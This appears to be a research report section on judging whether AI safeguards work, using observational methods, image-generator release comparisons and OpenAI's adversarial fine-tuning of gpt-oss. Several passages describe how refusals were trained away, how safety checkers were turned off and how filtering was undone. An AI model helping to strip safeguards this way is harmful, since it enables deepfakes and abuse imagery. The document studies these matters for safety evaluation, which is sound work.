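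The same check could work for image generators. Suppose one generator blocks pictures of real people, and its unfiltered rival has six times as many recorded fakes of real people per million images. A researcher could also count fake pictures of disasters with nobody in them, which the block doesn't cover. If the rival has three times as many of those, something other than the block must be raising its count, perhaps more dishonest users or more attention from fact-checkers. If that raised the counts for both kinds of fake by the same factor, the block would account for only a twofold difference (6 ÷ 3).

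*Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for a negative control outcome. The treatment must not affect it, even indirectly, and it must share the biases of the outcome that researchers care about. Fake disasters might fail the first condition. If people who choose the rival because it lacks the block also make fake disasters there, the block would affect both counts.

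Researchers can't fully test the second condition, and they often don't argue for it. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers that used negative controls, of which only 4.3% explained why the biases should match.

A control for press attention has to come to light in the same way as the main harm, as *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes* explains. In 2025, security researchers found that the Chinese company DeepSeek had left a database with over a million records open to anyone. Such a leak would be a poor control in a study of refusal training, even though refusal training couldn't have prevented it. Security firms find leaks by scanning servers, while harmful chatbot conversations usually come to light through users, relatives or reporters, so equal numbers of leaks at two labs wouldn't show that the press watches both equally.

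Finding no difference in the control outcome is only mildly reassuring, because there may be too few events to reveal a difference, or two biases may cancel out. *Negative controls* warns that the method can both miss real confounding and raise false alarms.

### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

Another approach is to accept that there may be an unmeasured confounder and calculate how strong it would have to be to explain the result. VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, proposed a simple measure called the *E-value*. If RR is the higher incident rate divided by the lower one, then

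**E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))**

For a sixfold ratio, the E-value is 6 + √30, or about 11.5. If a confounder were linked equally strongly to the release and the harm, each link would have to be at least 11.5-fold to explain the whole difference. For example, some type of user would have to be 11.5 times as common on the lax system as on the stricter one, and 11.5 times as likely as other users to cause harm.

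The two links needn't be equal. If a confounder is *a* times as common in one group and multiplies the risk by *b*, the most it can distort the ratio is

**B = (a × b) ÷ (a + b − 1)**

VanderWeele and Ding apply this to a study in which formula-fed babies were 3.9 times as likely as breastfed ones to die of respiratory infections. The study hadn't adjusted for smoking. If smoking were twice as common among mothers who used formula and quadrupled the baby's risk of death, B would be 8 ÷ 5 = 1.6. Dividing 3.9 by 1.6 still leaves a ratio of about 2.4, so smoking couldn't fully explain the result under those assumptions.

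An E-value of 11.5 shouldn't reassure us when the outcome is deliberate misuse of AI. Ordinary users almost never commit fraud by accident, so *b* is enormous for malicious intent and B nearly equals *a*. If a lax system attracted six times as large a share of malicious users as its rival, it would have six times the fraud even if the rival's safeguard did nothing. A sixfold difference in who uses a product doesn't seem far-fetched. *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions* (Ding and VanderWeele, 2015) proves the general rule that, for a confounder to explain away an observed ratio, both links must be at least as strong as that ratio and the stronger one must reach the E-value.

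John Snow's ratio of about seven to one between the cholera death rates of two London water companies' customers has an E-value of roughly 13. His result is far more convincing than a comparison of AI labs with a similar E-value, because it is hard to think of anything else that differed thirteenfold between neighbours who hadn't chosen their water supplier. AI labs differ in at least six ways that could confound the comparison. VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, decline to set a cut-off for a "large" E-value for this reason. They add that if three or four important confounders are known but unmeasured, researchers probably can't get a reasonable estimate from the data.

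Small numbers of incidents weaken the result further. VanderWeele and Ding recommend also calculating the E-value for the end of the confidence interval closest to no effect. In the invented comparison of two labs with 20 and four incidents, the ratio was also about six, but the interval started at about 1.5, which has an E-value of only 2.4.

The method can also show how easily confounding could hide a safeguard that works. As in the example of the strict and lax labs, a confounder with two links of about 3.4 each could make a safeguard that halves harm appear to do nothing. The E-value covers only confounding, not missed incidents or incidents attributed to the wrong model.

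### Comparisons that err in opposite directions

A third check, triangulation, is to ask the same question in several ways, each with a different weakness. *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology* (Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith, 2017) recommends stating the expected direction of each bias and looking for approaches whose biases point in opposite directions.

Suppose we want to know whether identity checks reduce fraud. We could compare similar products from two labs, only one of which checks identities. Fraudsters would prefer the product without checks, so this comparison probably exaggerates the benefit. We could also compare two products from a single lab that put checks only on the one it considered riskier. This comparison probably understates the benefit. If fraud is 70% lower with checks in the first comparison and 20% lower in the second, the true reduction is probably between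 the two, and the checks helped even in the comparison biased against them.

This reasoning depends on getting the direction of each bias right. The comparisons also have to measure the same effect, and Lawlor and colleagues stress that this includes comparing the same length of exposure. Identity checks that have been in place for two weeks may be less or more effective than checks that criminals have had a year to study.

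Running five statistical methods on one list of incidents doesn't count as triangulation, because all five would share any errors in the list. *Triangulation in biomedical research* cautions that separate studies can share an error too. Both fraud comparisons would depend on somebody noticing that a criminal had used AI and naming the right product. If investigators routinely attributed text from other models to ChatGPT, the two results could agree and both be wrong.

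### Do safety ratings predict incidents?

If one number could sum up how careful each lab is, researchers could test whether careful labs have fewer incidents, or adjust for general carelessness when they study a single safeguard. The AI Safety Index is the obvious candidate. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June. The index has 37 indicators in six areas, and overall scores can range from 0 to 4.3.

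The index also describes major incidents at each company. The last column below counts every event or lawsuit separately.

| Company | Overall score | Answered the index's survey | Incidents described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Yes | 2 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | Yes | 5 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Yes | 6 |
| Meta | 1.32 | Yes | 1 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | Yes | 1 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | No | 1 |
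| xAI | 0.65 | No | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | No | 2 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | No | 1 |

Companies with better ratings tend to have more incidents, with a correlation of about +0.64 between score and number of incidents. This doesn't show that safety work causes harm, because OpenAI and Google have far more users than Mistral and the table doesn't adjust for use.

The result also depends on what counts as one incident. Grok's sexualised images are a single entry. If each of the roughly 3 million images counted separately, the correlation would become −0.28, and xAI would account for practically all of it.

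Some entries have little to do with the company's safeguards. Five of Google's six are lawsuits over Character.AI, which Google describes as a separate company that ran its own models. Mistral's only entry is the theft of its source code.

Even with better incident data, nine companies would be a small sample. With nine points, a correlation has to be at least 0.67 in either direction to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If the true correlation were −0.5, which would be an important finding, a study of nine companies would detect it only about a quarter of the time. Adjusting for the six confounders would make the problem worse, because the analyst would have to estimate eight unknowns from nine companies.

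The scores also partly measure openness. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that companies control what they disclose and that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice. The five companies that answered its survey have the five highest scores. Careful companies may be more willing to answer questions, but a secretive company with excellent safeguards would still score badly. Openness affects the incident count too, since we know about the spying campaign that used Claude Code largely because Anthropic published a report on it.

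Changes in disclosure can also confound comparisons of the same companies over time. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that documented incidents were rising while developers became less transparent in 2025. A rating based on disclosure could fall as incidents rose even if no company had changed its safeguards.

Using the grades to predict incidents is also somewhat circular, because the handling of major incidents is one of the 37 indicators. This indicator affects the grade for current harms most. Reviewers cited Grok's images when they gave xAI an F in that area, so using the F to predict those images would prove nothing. Leaving out that area would reduce the problem, but the reviewers had still read about the incidents when they graded the other areas.

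Much of the index covers things that could hardly affect misuse by customers, such as whistleblowing policies. These could serve as a negative control. If a company's whistleblowing grade predicted fake images as well as its safety-test results did, both would probably be proxies for something else, such as the company's size or nationality.

The index is still useful for learning what each company says it does. For comparing releases, the entries on watermarks or outside testing are more informative than the overall grade, because a researcher can at least say how a watermark might prevent a particular harm.

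### When an imperfect comparison is good enough

Doctors were right to conclude that smoking causes lung cancer, even though no trial had randomly assigned people to smoke for decades. Labs and governments have to decide on safeguards now. If they ignore every comparison that has confounders, they will have to rely on intuition or the labs' own assurances, which can also be biased.

Very large differences between systems are hard to attribute to confounders alone. If each of the six confounders inflated the ratio between two systems by half, together they would inflate it about elevenfold (1.5⁶ ≈ 11.4). That could produce a sixfold ratio where no real difference exists, but correcting a hundredfold ratio by the same factor would still leave a difference of almost nine to one.

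Knowing how a safeguard works makes it easier to distinguish its effect from a confounder's. If a filter blocks pictures of real people, those pictures should become less common once the filter is introduced, while pictures of fake disasters should be unaffected. The lab's logs should also show the blocked requests. A confounder such as press attention could reduce total misuse, but it would be unlikely to match all of these details.

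Repetition is the most common argument for trusting a comparison, but it is easily overrated. The epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill, whom Lawlor and colleagues quote, looked for results "repeatedly observed by different persons, in different places, circumstances and times". The variety of circumstances is essential. If people with harmful aims always move to the least guarded image generator, ten comparisons of strict and lax generators will all exaggerate the value of filters. It would be more persuasive if misuse fell when a notoriously lax company added a filter and rose when a strict company with respectable customers removed one.

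The evidence needed also depends on how much the safeguard burdens the lab and legitimate users. One large, plausible difference could reasonably justify adding a filter that is cheap to run and rarely blocks legitimate requests. Restricting a model to 50 organisations needs stronger evidence, because it keeps the model from thousands of people who would use it to fix their own software.

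## Image generators: hosted or downloadable

Between April and August 2022, three companies presented powerful systems that turn written descriptions into pictures, and each gave the public a different level of access. OpenAI ran DALL·E 2 on its own servers, Stability AI let anyone download Stable Diffusion, and Google published examples from Imagen but gave outsiders no access. Simon Willison described Stable Diffusion that August as similar to DALL·E, except that its makers had "released the whole thing".

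### Three releases in five months

OpenAI first opened DALL·E to 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users, and in May it began adding up to 1,000 people a week from a waitlist. It dropped the waitlist in September, when 1.5 million people were making 2 million images a day, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022).

According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2*, the company removed the most explicit images from the training data, filtered written requests and uploaded pictures, and used software and staff to watch for misuse. It also tried to prevent the system from generating realistic images of real people's faces.

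These measures seemed to work well at first. *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022) reported that users had made over 3 million images by mid-May. OpenAI had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images that people downloaded or shared publicly, and reviewers confirmed about 30% of those as violations. That is at most 150 confirmed violations per million such images. But OpenAI had admitted only a small number of users by then and had asked them not to share realistic faces, so the rate is weak evidence of what the general public would have done.

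Stability AI also began with limited access. ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) reported that the company gave Stable Diffusion to just over a thousand researchers in August. Stability AI planned a public release soon afterward, but someone leaked the weights first. The AI Incident Database records that people used the leaked model to make pornographic fakes of celebrities.

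The leak of Stability AI's weights isn't a very useful natural experiment, even though it was outside the company's control. The database dates the leak to 17 August, and Stability AI published the weights itself on 22 August. Five days is too short to compare what happens with and without the weights available.

Imagen is even harder to use in a comparison. Solaiman classes it as fully closed, so there was no public use from which to calculate a misuse rate. Google's decision kept the public from misusing Imagen, but it may have prevented very little misuse of image generators in general, because Stable Diffusion was available about three months later.

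The table compares the other two systems in late August 2022. The DALL·E 2 price comes from OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022), and most of the Stable Diffusion details come from Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release*.

| | DALL·E 2 | Stable Diffusion, downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Waitlist | Anyone |
| Price | Some free credits, then $15 for 115 requests | No charge per image |
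| Equipment | A web browser | A graphics card with about 7 GB of memory |
| Sexual images in training data | Most explicit ones removed | Included |
| Pictures of real people | Restricted | No filter |
| Other checks | Filters on requests and uploads, monitoring | A safety classifier with adjustable settings |
| Response to misuse | OpenAI could close the account | Licence terms only |

### What users could remove

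Anyone running Stable Diffusion at home could adjust its safety checker or leave it out. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) studied image models that someone had trained further to produce a particular style, person or kind of content, and that were advertised for purposes the main sharing sites prohibit or restrict. Of the 1,141 complete models it found, only 45 included the standard safety checker, and eight of those came with instructions for turning it off. The checker was meant to stop the people who use these models, though most people who download Stable Diffusion may well leave it on.

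Filtering the training data is harder to undo, because a model that has never seen explicit images is worse at making them. OpenAI tested this by training two copies of an earlier image model, GLIDE, with the same settings, one on the full data and one on filtered data. The filtered copy generally produced less explicit and violent imagery when asked for it. Since nothing else differed, the filter must have caused the change.

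The filter also unexpectedly made the word "woman" 14% less frequent in the image captions, but "man" only 6% less frequent. When asked for a CEO, the filtered model produced images almost entirely of men. OpenAI largely corrected the imbalance in the captions by giving some of the remaining images more weight during training.

Stability AI removed sexual images from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2, which it released in November 2022. Many users were angry. According to The Decoder, Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, replied that no critic had explained why a model should include both sexual content and images of children. He also pointed out that users could put sexual content back by training the model further.

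Users could also keep using the old version, Stable Diffusion 1.5. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, found that it was still the most popular model for explicit imagery because users disliked the more heavily filtered versions. Around the end of 2024, people were still downloading it over 3 million times a month from Hugging Face alone.

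Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* that researchers later got sexually explicit images from the newer version too. The paper's experiments tested a different proposal, removing all pictures of children from the training data so that a model can't combine them with sexual content. For legal and ethical reasons, they tested a harmless substitute, whether models could still depict a child wearing glasses.

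The best of more than 20 automated methods missed 6% of the pictures of children, which would be millions of pictures in a dataset of billions. Filtering made the substitute image somewhat harder to produce with a closed model, but further training could undo the effect of even a perfect filter. Creţu and colleagues concluded that current methods give closed models limited protection and open models none. The filtered models were also worse at ordinary requests, such as pictures of playgrounds.

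A safeguard that helps on a hosted system can do almost nothing on a downloadable one, so researchers can't assume that filtering would have the same effect on Stable Diffusion as they measured on DALL·E 2.

### What investigators see of abuse imagery

The Internet Watch Foundation is a British charity that finds child sexual abuse imagery online and works to have it removed. Its *Harm without limits* (2026) reports that in 2025 the charity's analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as showing realistic abuse. It calls open-source systems the "tool of choice" for offenders who make this material, because the systems run privately and have no meaningful moderation.

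The analysts also saw offenders on dark web forums warning one another against hosted tools. Some forums ban people who try to use these tools for this purpose. Members worry that a company will record their activity and that someone could trace it to them.

This is unusually direct evidence about a particular safeguard. A difference in incident counts could have many causes, but here the people the safeguard targets say why they avoid it. They cite monitoring and traceability, not the quality of the filters. A hosted system's records may therefore prevent some misuse even if its filters are poor, as long as offenders believe someone could identify them.

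However, the evidence comes from people who use dark web forums because they want anonymity. Other users seem much less worried about being traced, and those who don't expect punishment have little reason to be. Traceability did not stop people from using Grok, which is also hosted, to make millions of sexualised images.

The totals are also a poor guide to how quickly the problem is growing. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* explains that they depend partly on where the foundation's analysts look and what the public reports. Its two-year total of 15,036 items implies about 7,000 in 2024.

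| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports containing AI-generated abuse imagery | 193 | 491 | Up 154% |
| Images and videos | About 7,000 | 8,029 | Up about 15% |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | Up about 260-fold |
| Still images | About 7,000 | 4,586 | Down about a third |

These figures could support a claim that the problem had grown sharply, grown slowly or, for still images, shrunk. Analysts told the IWF that some offenders may have switched from still images to video as open video models became available in 2025. Much of the material is also hidden on private devices and encrypted networks. If open models are the ones people use in private, the IWF's count probably misses more of their output than of hosted tools' output.

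### How displacement changes the estimate

When a hosted service blocks or deters people, some will give up and others will switch to a different tool. A safeguard can therefore prevent much less harm overall than the host's own figures suggest.

Suppose that people would make 1,000 abusive images a month on a hosted service without monitoring, and that monitoring cuts this to 100. The host can say that it prevented 900. Let *d* be the share of those 900 images whose makers move to another tool, and let *m* be the number of images they make there for each one they would have made on the hosted service. Then

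**images prevented overall = 900 × (1 − d × m)**

| Share displaced (*d*) | Images made elsewhere for each one displaced (*m*) | Images made elsewhere | Prevented overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 900 |
| Half | 1 | 450 | 450 |
| Half | 2 | 900 | 0 |
| Two-thirds | 2 | 1,200 | −300 |

In the last row, the safeguard increases the total. This could happen because a downloaded model has no charge per image and no daily limit, so someone who installs one may make far more images than before. But many people won't go to the trouble of installing one, and those who do may make fewer images if it is difficult to use. Neither *d* nor *m* is known for DALL·E 2.

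Both numbers can change while the safeguard stays the same. In August 2022, switching from DALL·E 2 to Stable Diffusion usually required a good graphics card and some patience. Simple apps now do the same work, so displacement is probably easier, and a hosted safeguard may prevent less overall than it did in 2022.

In at least one well-known case, people who make fake sexual images moved elsewhere after a ban. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) recounts how Reddit in 2018 banned a forum for such images that had around 90,000 subscribers, and many members moved to a website dedicated to deepfakes. It is unclear from this account what share of members moved, and the ban may also have kept new people from discovering the practice.

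### Civitai's new rules

Sites that share altered models, of which Civitai is the best known, are another place to look for displacement. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) found 34,439 models on Civitai that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity", with almost 15 million downloads by the end of 2024. Not all of the subjects were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. In a closer study of about 2,000 such models on Civitai and Hugging Face, 96% depicted women.

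Hugging Face prohibited content published without the consent of the people shown, but Civitai allowed models of real people as long as the pictures advertising them weren't sexual. Hawkins and colleagues found that 11% of the altered versions of Stable Diffusion they examined on Civitai were made to depict a real person, compared with 0.3% on Hugging Face. For Flux, a newer family of open models, the shares were 35% on Civitai and 14% on Hugging Face.

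Both sites shared versions of the same downloadable models, so the availability of the weights can't explain these gaps. The sites' rules might explain them, but the sites also attract different people, and the researchers selected models from each in a somewhat different way. Hugging Face's rule clearly wasn't the only influence, because it was the same for both model families, yet the gap was about 40-fold for Stable Diffusion and less than threefold for Flux.

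Civitai tightened its general content policy on 23 April 2025. In May, after new regulations and pressure from payment companies, it banned models designed to recreate real people (*Video Deepfake Abuse*, 2025).

Wang and colleagues saw the effects of the April change in their collection of 23,947 altered models from eight sites. The day after Civitai's announcement, a huge batch of its models appeared on an archive site that publishes no content rules. New uploads to Civitai hardly changed, going from 451 in April to 446 in May.

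The researchers call this a migration, but "copying" may be a better word, because an archive can copy thousands of models in a day without any user changing sites. Their collection includes any model that at least one major site restricts, not just abusive ones. Most of it is sexual content or copyrighted characters, some of which is legal in many countries. Only 935 of the models were for depicting real people, so we can learn almost nothing about the May ban from the figures for April and May.

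The ban probably made such models harder to find on Civitai, but we can't tell from these two studies by how much. Hawkins and colleagues found 34,439 on Civitai alone by collecting every model with a particular tag. Wang and colleagues found their 935 using a short list of search terms, and kept only models that clearly advertised a restricted purpose. Because the methods differ, the 97% gap between the counts doesn't measure the ban's effect.

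Deleting a model from one site doesn't delete copies elsewhere. Wang and colleagues found 997 models that Civitai had removed but that were still available through the archive, about 12% of the restricted models there. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) studied models that members of one online community shared for making fake nude images, nearly all of them through an archive. The original host had deleted 63% of the archived models at least once, but they were still available.

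The second figure is probably so much higher because people have the most reason to share an archive link when the original is gone. Neither percentage measures the chance that a deleted model survives. To estimate that, a researcher would need to get a list of everything Civitai deleted and check how much was still available elsewhere.

People had downloaded the celebrity models almost 15 million times before the ban, and even a perfect deletion would not have removed the copies on their computers.

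### The case for open models, and other points of control

Open models have uses that a count of incidents leaves out. Stability AI's *Implications of AI for the Creative Process* (2023), a submission to the US Congress, argues that open release lets developers adapt a model to new purposes and helps artists work faster. The company has an interest in saying so, but usage data gives the claim some support. Wang and colleagues found 1,102 GitHub projects that used models from their collection. They could determine the purpose of 862, and identified only 15 projects as designed for harmful services. Another 48 were for research or testing.

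Openness also helps people find problems. Stability AI's *Stable Safety* says that open models let researchers and authorities "look under the hood". Thiel's report, for example, revealed that LAION-5B, a public dataset used to train Stable Diffusion, contained known images of child sexual abuse. Outsiders couldn't have checked DALL·E 2's training data this way because OpenAI hadn't published it. Open models also help people who build detectors for fake images, since they can make as many examples as they need and know exactly which model produced each one.

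It may therefore be that some of the harm in incidents involving open models comes with these benefits, and some would have happened anyway. People could make fake nudes with photo editors long before 2022, though it took more time and skill. The risk that a release adds to that of existing tools is its *marginal risk*.

Publishing the weights doesn't remove every means of control either. Ding and colleagues map 11 kinds of technology that help people make or spread fake intimate images, including apps, search engines, app stores, hosting services and payment companies. Many people who want such images can't run a model themselves, so they use an app or pay someone else to do it. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) describes a system on Civitai that let users offer a reward for the content they wanted.

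These services are businesses, so other companies can pressure them, as payment companies did when they pushed Civitai to change its rules. This kind of control is likely to work best against casual users, who depend on convenient services. It will do much less to stop the committed offenders the IWF describes, because they already have the models and share them privately.

### Did publishing the weights cause the difference?

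Celebrity fakes appeared within days of the Stable Diffusion leak, while OpenAI's early figures for DALL·E 2 showed very few violations. Publishing the weights may explain this difference, but the two releases also differed in their filters, price and audience.

DALL·E 2 restricted pictures of real people, and Stable Diffusion had no such filter. If Stability AI had only hosted the model, still without a filter, users could have made the same celebrity fakes on its website, so the missing filter could explain the first incidents by itself. Releasing the weights mattered more afterward, because Stability AI couldn't add a filter to copies people already had.

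Price could explain some of the difference in volume. At OpenAI's rates, 10,000 requests cost about $1,300, but someone with a suitable computer could run as many on Stable Diffusion for little more than the cost of electricity. Even without safeguards, a hosted service would discourage mass production if it charged enough.

Comparing DALL·E 2 with Stable Diffusion exaggerates the benefit of hosting because their users differed. OpenAI picked its first users, and people who wanted forbidden images had a good reason to choose Stable Diffusion. Some of them may have tried DALL·E 2 first. If so, OpenAI's safeguards displaced the harm instead of preventing it, and the comparison counts the same images as both a success for OpenAI and a failure for Stability AI.

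The records for the two generators aren't comparable either. OpenAI searched its own service for violations, but what we know about the misuse of downloaded copies of Stable Diffusion comes from journalists, charities and academics. DALL·E 2 users were making over 4 million images a day by November 2022, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022), but there is no equivalent total for Stable Diffusion.

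The conclusions about which safeguards users can remove are stronger, because they don't depend on incident counts. It is much less clear how many harmful images OpenAI prevented by keeping DALL·E 2 on its own servers, because that depends on how many people used other image generators instead.

A better comparison would use one model that is both hosted and downloadable. Stability AI published Stable Diffusion and also hosted it on a website called DreamStudio, but nobody has logs from the downloaded copies. Comparing two hosts would avoid this problem. Wang and colleagues found 3,930 of the restricted models on offer through two commercial APIs. If two such companies ran the same model and only one filtered requests, their logs could show what the filter does when neither group of users has the weights. The companies don't publish how much people use these models.

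## Language models: API or downloadable weights

OpenAI published the weights of GPT-2 in 2019, then offered GPT-3 only through an API. Its reasons for the change still shape the debate over how to release models. However, the two releases are a poor natural experiment because GPT-3 was much more capable than GPT-2.

### Nine quiet months

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but published only the smallest of its four versions. It worried that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. It released the next two sizes in May and August, and the largest in November.

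Meanwhile, OpenAI monitored public forums, including some where people had organised disinformation and hate campaigns. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that people there discussed misusing GPT-2, including for *phishing*, which means sending messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money. But OpenAI found no sign that anyone was writing the code to do it, and the discussions had declined by mid-May. OpenAI (2024) later told the US government that the lack of significant misuse had given it the confidence to publish the full model.

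By November, withholding the largest version of GPT-2 would not have stopped a determined person from getting something like it. Students at Brown University had rebuilt GPT-2 and published a similar model, and Salesforce had released a large language model of its own. A student in Munich had also rebuilt GPT-2 but decided against publishing it.

OpenAI said it put GPT-3 behind an API in 2020 mainly to earn money for its research and to be able to cut off harmful uses, which it couldn't do with published weights. Rivals soon released the weights of models about as large, including Meta's OPT-175B and BigScience's BLOOM, and Meta's Llama leaked in 2023. GPT-3 and OPT-175B would be a better pair to compare than GPT-3 and GPT-2, but only OpenAI had logs of what people did with its model.

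The lack of observed misuse is good evidence that amateurs weren't misusing GPT-2, because they tend to discuss their plans in public. It is weak evidence about governments and skilled criminals, as Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged. Suppose 20 groups had been using GPT-2 for fraud. If OpenAI had a 30% chance of noticing each group, its chance of missing all 20 would have been less than 0.1%. If it had only a 5% chance of noticing each one, its chance of missing them all would have been 36%.

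GPT-2 was also awkward to misuse, because getting convincing messages out of it took a lot of human supervision. Solaiman and colleagues expected the danger to grow once someone built an easy interface. The months with little sign of misuse may therefore reflect the model's limits more than the safety of publishing weights.

### Marginal risk, applied to phishing

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor et al., 2024) proposes a six-step framework for assessing the marginal risk of an open release. The table applies the six steps to phishing.

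| Step | Phishing with a downloaded model |
|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | A criminal uses the model to write personal emails that trick employees into revealing passwords |
| 2. Assess the existing risk | Criminals already write such emails by hand, copy old ones or use hosted chatbots |
| 3. Assess the existing defences | Spam filters, browser warnings and login codes can work whoever wrote the email |
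| 4. Look for evidence of marginal risk | Compare the number of victims with the number when criminals use the next best tool |
| 5. Ask how easily defenders can adapt | Filters can learn from new emails, and companies can stop relying on passwords |
| 6. State the uncertainty and assumptions | How many criminals does poor writing hold back, and how many would a host catch? |

The fourth step depends on which tool counts as the next-best alternative to the downloaded model. In a hypothetical example, a criminal tricks 10 people a month with emails written without AI, 18 with a hosted chatbot and 20 with a downloaded model. The downloaded model adds 10 victims a month compared with writing without AI, but only 2 compared with the chatbot.

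If the chatbot's host immediately catches half of the criminals and those criminals go back to writing by hand, the average for hosted users falls to 14 victims each, and the downloaded model adds six. But if an equally good model is already available for download, publishing another adds none. Claims about marginal risk therefore mean little without a stated alternative.

There is some evidence for the second step. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) cites OpenAI's reports of criminals and other hostile groups using existing language models for phishing and similar purposes. Hosting clearly doesn't prevent all phishing, but we can't infer from these reports how many more victims there would have been if the same people had downloaded a model. Kapoor and colleagues found this kind of gap in much of the research they reviewed,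 and concluded that the research was insufficient to establish the marginal risk of open models.

### Fine-tuning gpt-oss for harm

In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two new language models, called gpt-oss. Before the release, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make the larger one. They assumed the attacker had technical skill and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. They trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests, then to be as good as possible at biology or hacking.

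Removing the model's refusals was easy, but making it much more capable was harder. The refusal rate for unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities.

The altered model scored lower than o3, a hosted OpenAI model, on three of four biology tests and one point higher on the fourth. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" capability level, at which a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. On a separate set of tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, the altered model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's open-weight R1-0528 with web browsing.

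The extra training made little difference to hacking ability. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that the altered model did not reach "High" in either area.

The study also cast doubt on data filtering, a safeguard that should still work after a model's weights are published. OpenAI had roughly halved some biology-related data in gpt-oss's training, yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a similarly capable OpenAI model without that reduction. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, cite other experiments in which filtering did reduce dangerous biological knowledge, and suggest that the details of the filter matter. A "yes" for data filtering in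 a table of safeguards could therefore mean a strong protection or one with no measurable effect.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss added little to the biological risk from existing open models. If anything, their comparison overstates the added risk, because they gave harmful training only to gpt-oss, and an attacker could also have given it to the DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen models they tested.

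For hacking, however, they compared gpt-oss only with o3. This tested gpt-oss's absolute ability but didn't measure how much it added to what people could already download. Later figures from CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, help fill that gap by showing the percentage of tasks each model solved on two hacking tests.

| Model | Access | Cybench | CVE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
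| GPT-5 | Hosted | 73.5 | 65.6 |
| gpt-oss | Weights | 49.5 | 42.2 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Weights | 40.0 | 50.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Weights | 40.0 | 36.7 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | Weights | 35.5 | 36.0 |

On these tests, gpt-oss scored 14 and 6 points higher than R1-0528, which was already available when OpenAI released gpt-oss. The release may therefore have advanced open models' hacking ability somewhat, though gpt-oss remained far behind GPT-5. The table doesn't include the Kimi and Qwen models that OpenAI used in its biology comparison, so the real advance could be smaller.

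METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, made 17 recommendations about the study's methods, of which OpenAI adopted nine by its own count and eight by METR's (METR, 2025). OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for "High" biological capability in advance, but it did not reveal them. Readers can check that gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests, but they cannot tell how close either model came to the thresholds. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its review.

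Wallace and colleagues warn against judging releases by marginal risk alone. If each new open model is 5% more capable than the previous best, every release looks almost harmless, but after 15 releases the best open model is twice as capable. They recommend also limiting absolute risk, so that a series of small steps can't lead to a very dangerous model without anyone objecting.

### How far open models are behind

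Chinese companies made the most capable open models of 2026. CAISI has tested several Chinese models since September 2025, when it found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. Two months later, it judged Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1.

Evaluators usually express the gap as the number of months between the release of an open model and the release of the hosted model it matches. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* gives one such estimate. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives two more for GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the same model for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Barry's *Open-weight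 AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers its successor, GLM-5.3.

| Estimate by | Open model and skill | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, hacking | About 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, short hacking tasks | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, long simulated attacks | Just under 7 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 |

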